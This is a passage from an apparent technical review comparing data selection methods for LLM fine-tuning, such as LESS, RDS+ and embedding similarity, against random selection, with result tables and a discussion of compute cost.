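| Pool and model | Five random selections | LESS | Best of the six methods | Long examples from each cluster |
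|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2-7B | 57.0 to 59.3 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| OpenHermes, Llama3-8B | 51.6 to 54.0 | 50.8 | 53.5 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2-7B | 58.5 to 59.6 | 53.8 | 60.5 | 58.6 |
| WildChat, Llama3-8B | 52.8 to 54.4 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 55.5 |

In 5 of 24 comparisons, a method beat all five random selections, when about 4 would be expected by chance. In 10, a method did worse than all five, so some methods were harmful. LESS may have done poorly because its anchors were 1,000 random examples from each pool, whereas it was designed for a specific target. Choosing long examples improved Llama3-8B's results on benchmarks that aren't scored by a judge, which suggests that long answers can be better training data.

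The paper also reports that no method was significantly better than random selection. That test adds little, because it mixes scores from different benchmarks, which range from about 30 to over 80, and a two-point improvement would be undetectable in that spread. The five random selections are more informative, and they show how misleading a single random baseline could be.

When there is a clear target, similarity of internal representations is a stronger rival. Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for each of seven tasks and averaged the results for Llama 2 7B:

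| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced random selection | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not tested |
| GTR, a separate embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+, the model's own representations | 46.4 | 50.5 |

A larger pool helped the methods that could find relevant examples and hurt those that mainly found unusual ones. LESS beat random selection on the smaller pool, but calculating gradients for the larger pool required too much compute.

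It is harder for any of these scoring methods to beat random selection when total compute is held equal. Even with one forward pass per example, scoring 5.8 million examples of average length takes as much compute as training on nearly a million for two epochs. A developer who selects at random could use that compute for more training. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ made up for the compute used in scoring only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. Above that size, it scored about two points higher than random selection while using less compute.

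Jiao and colleagues repeated the comparison in DATE-LM with Llama 3 8B and data from Tulu 3. The last column gives compute relative to random selection:

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of three) | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

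LESS did no better than random selection on any of the three tasks. RDS+ did better on two, though its lead on BBH is small given that the three random selections ranged from 65.3 to 66.3. For pretraining data, every method beat random selection, but by about one point at most. A classifier that rates documents' educational value matched or beat gradient similarity with a tenth of the compute.

Gradient-based methods did better in the most recent comparison than in earlier ones. Nayak and colleagues selected 500 to 10,000 examples and averaged results over three seeds. With the Tulu 2 pool and Llama 2 7B, LESS did best on three of five tasks and RDS+ on one, while random selection was competitive on the fifth. Random selection also caught up on several tasks as the selections grew. With Dolci Instruct, a newer pool, the embedding methods matched or beat LESS. A ranking of methods from one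 pool may not hold for another, so a developer should run the test on their own pool.

Nayak and colleagues also used the original model, with no fine-tuning, as a baseline, which many studies omit. In some settings, even the best selection did not improve on it. In such cases, beating random selection may only mean that the chosen examples did less damage than random ones.
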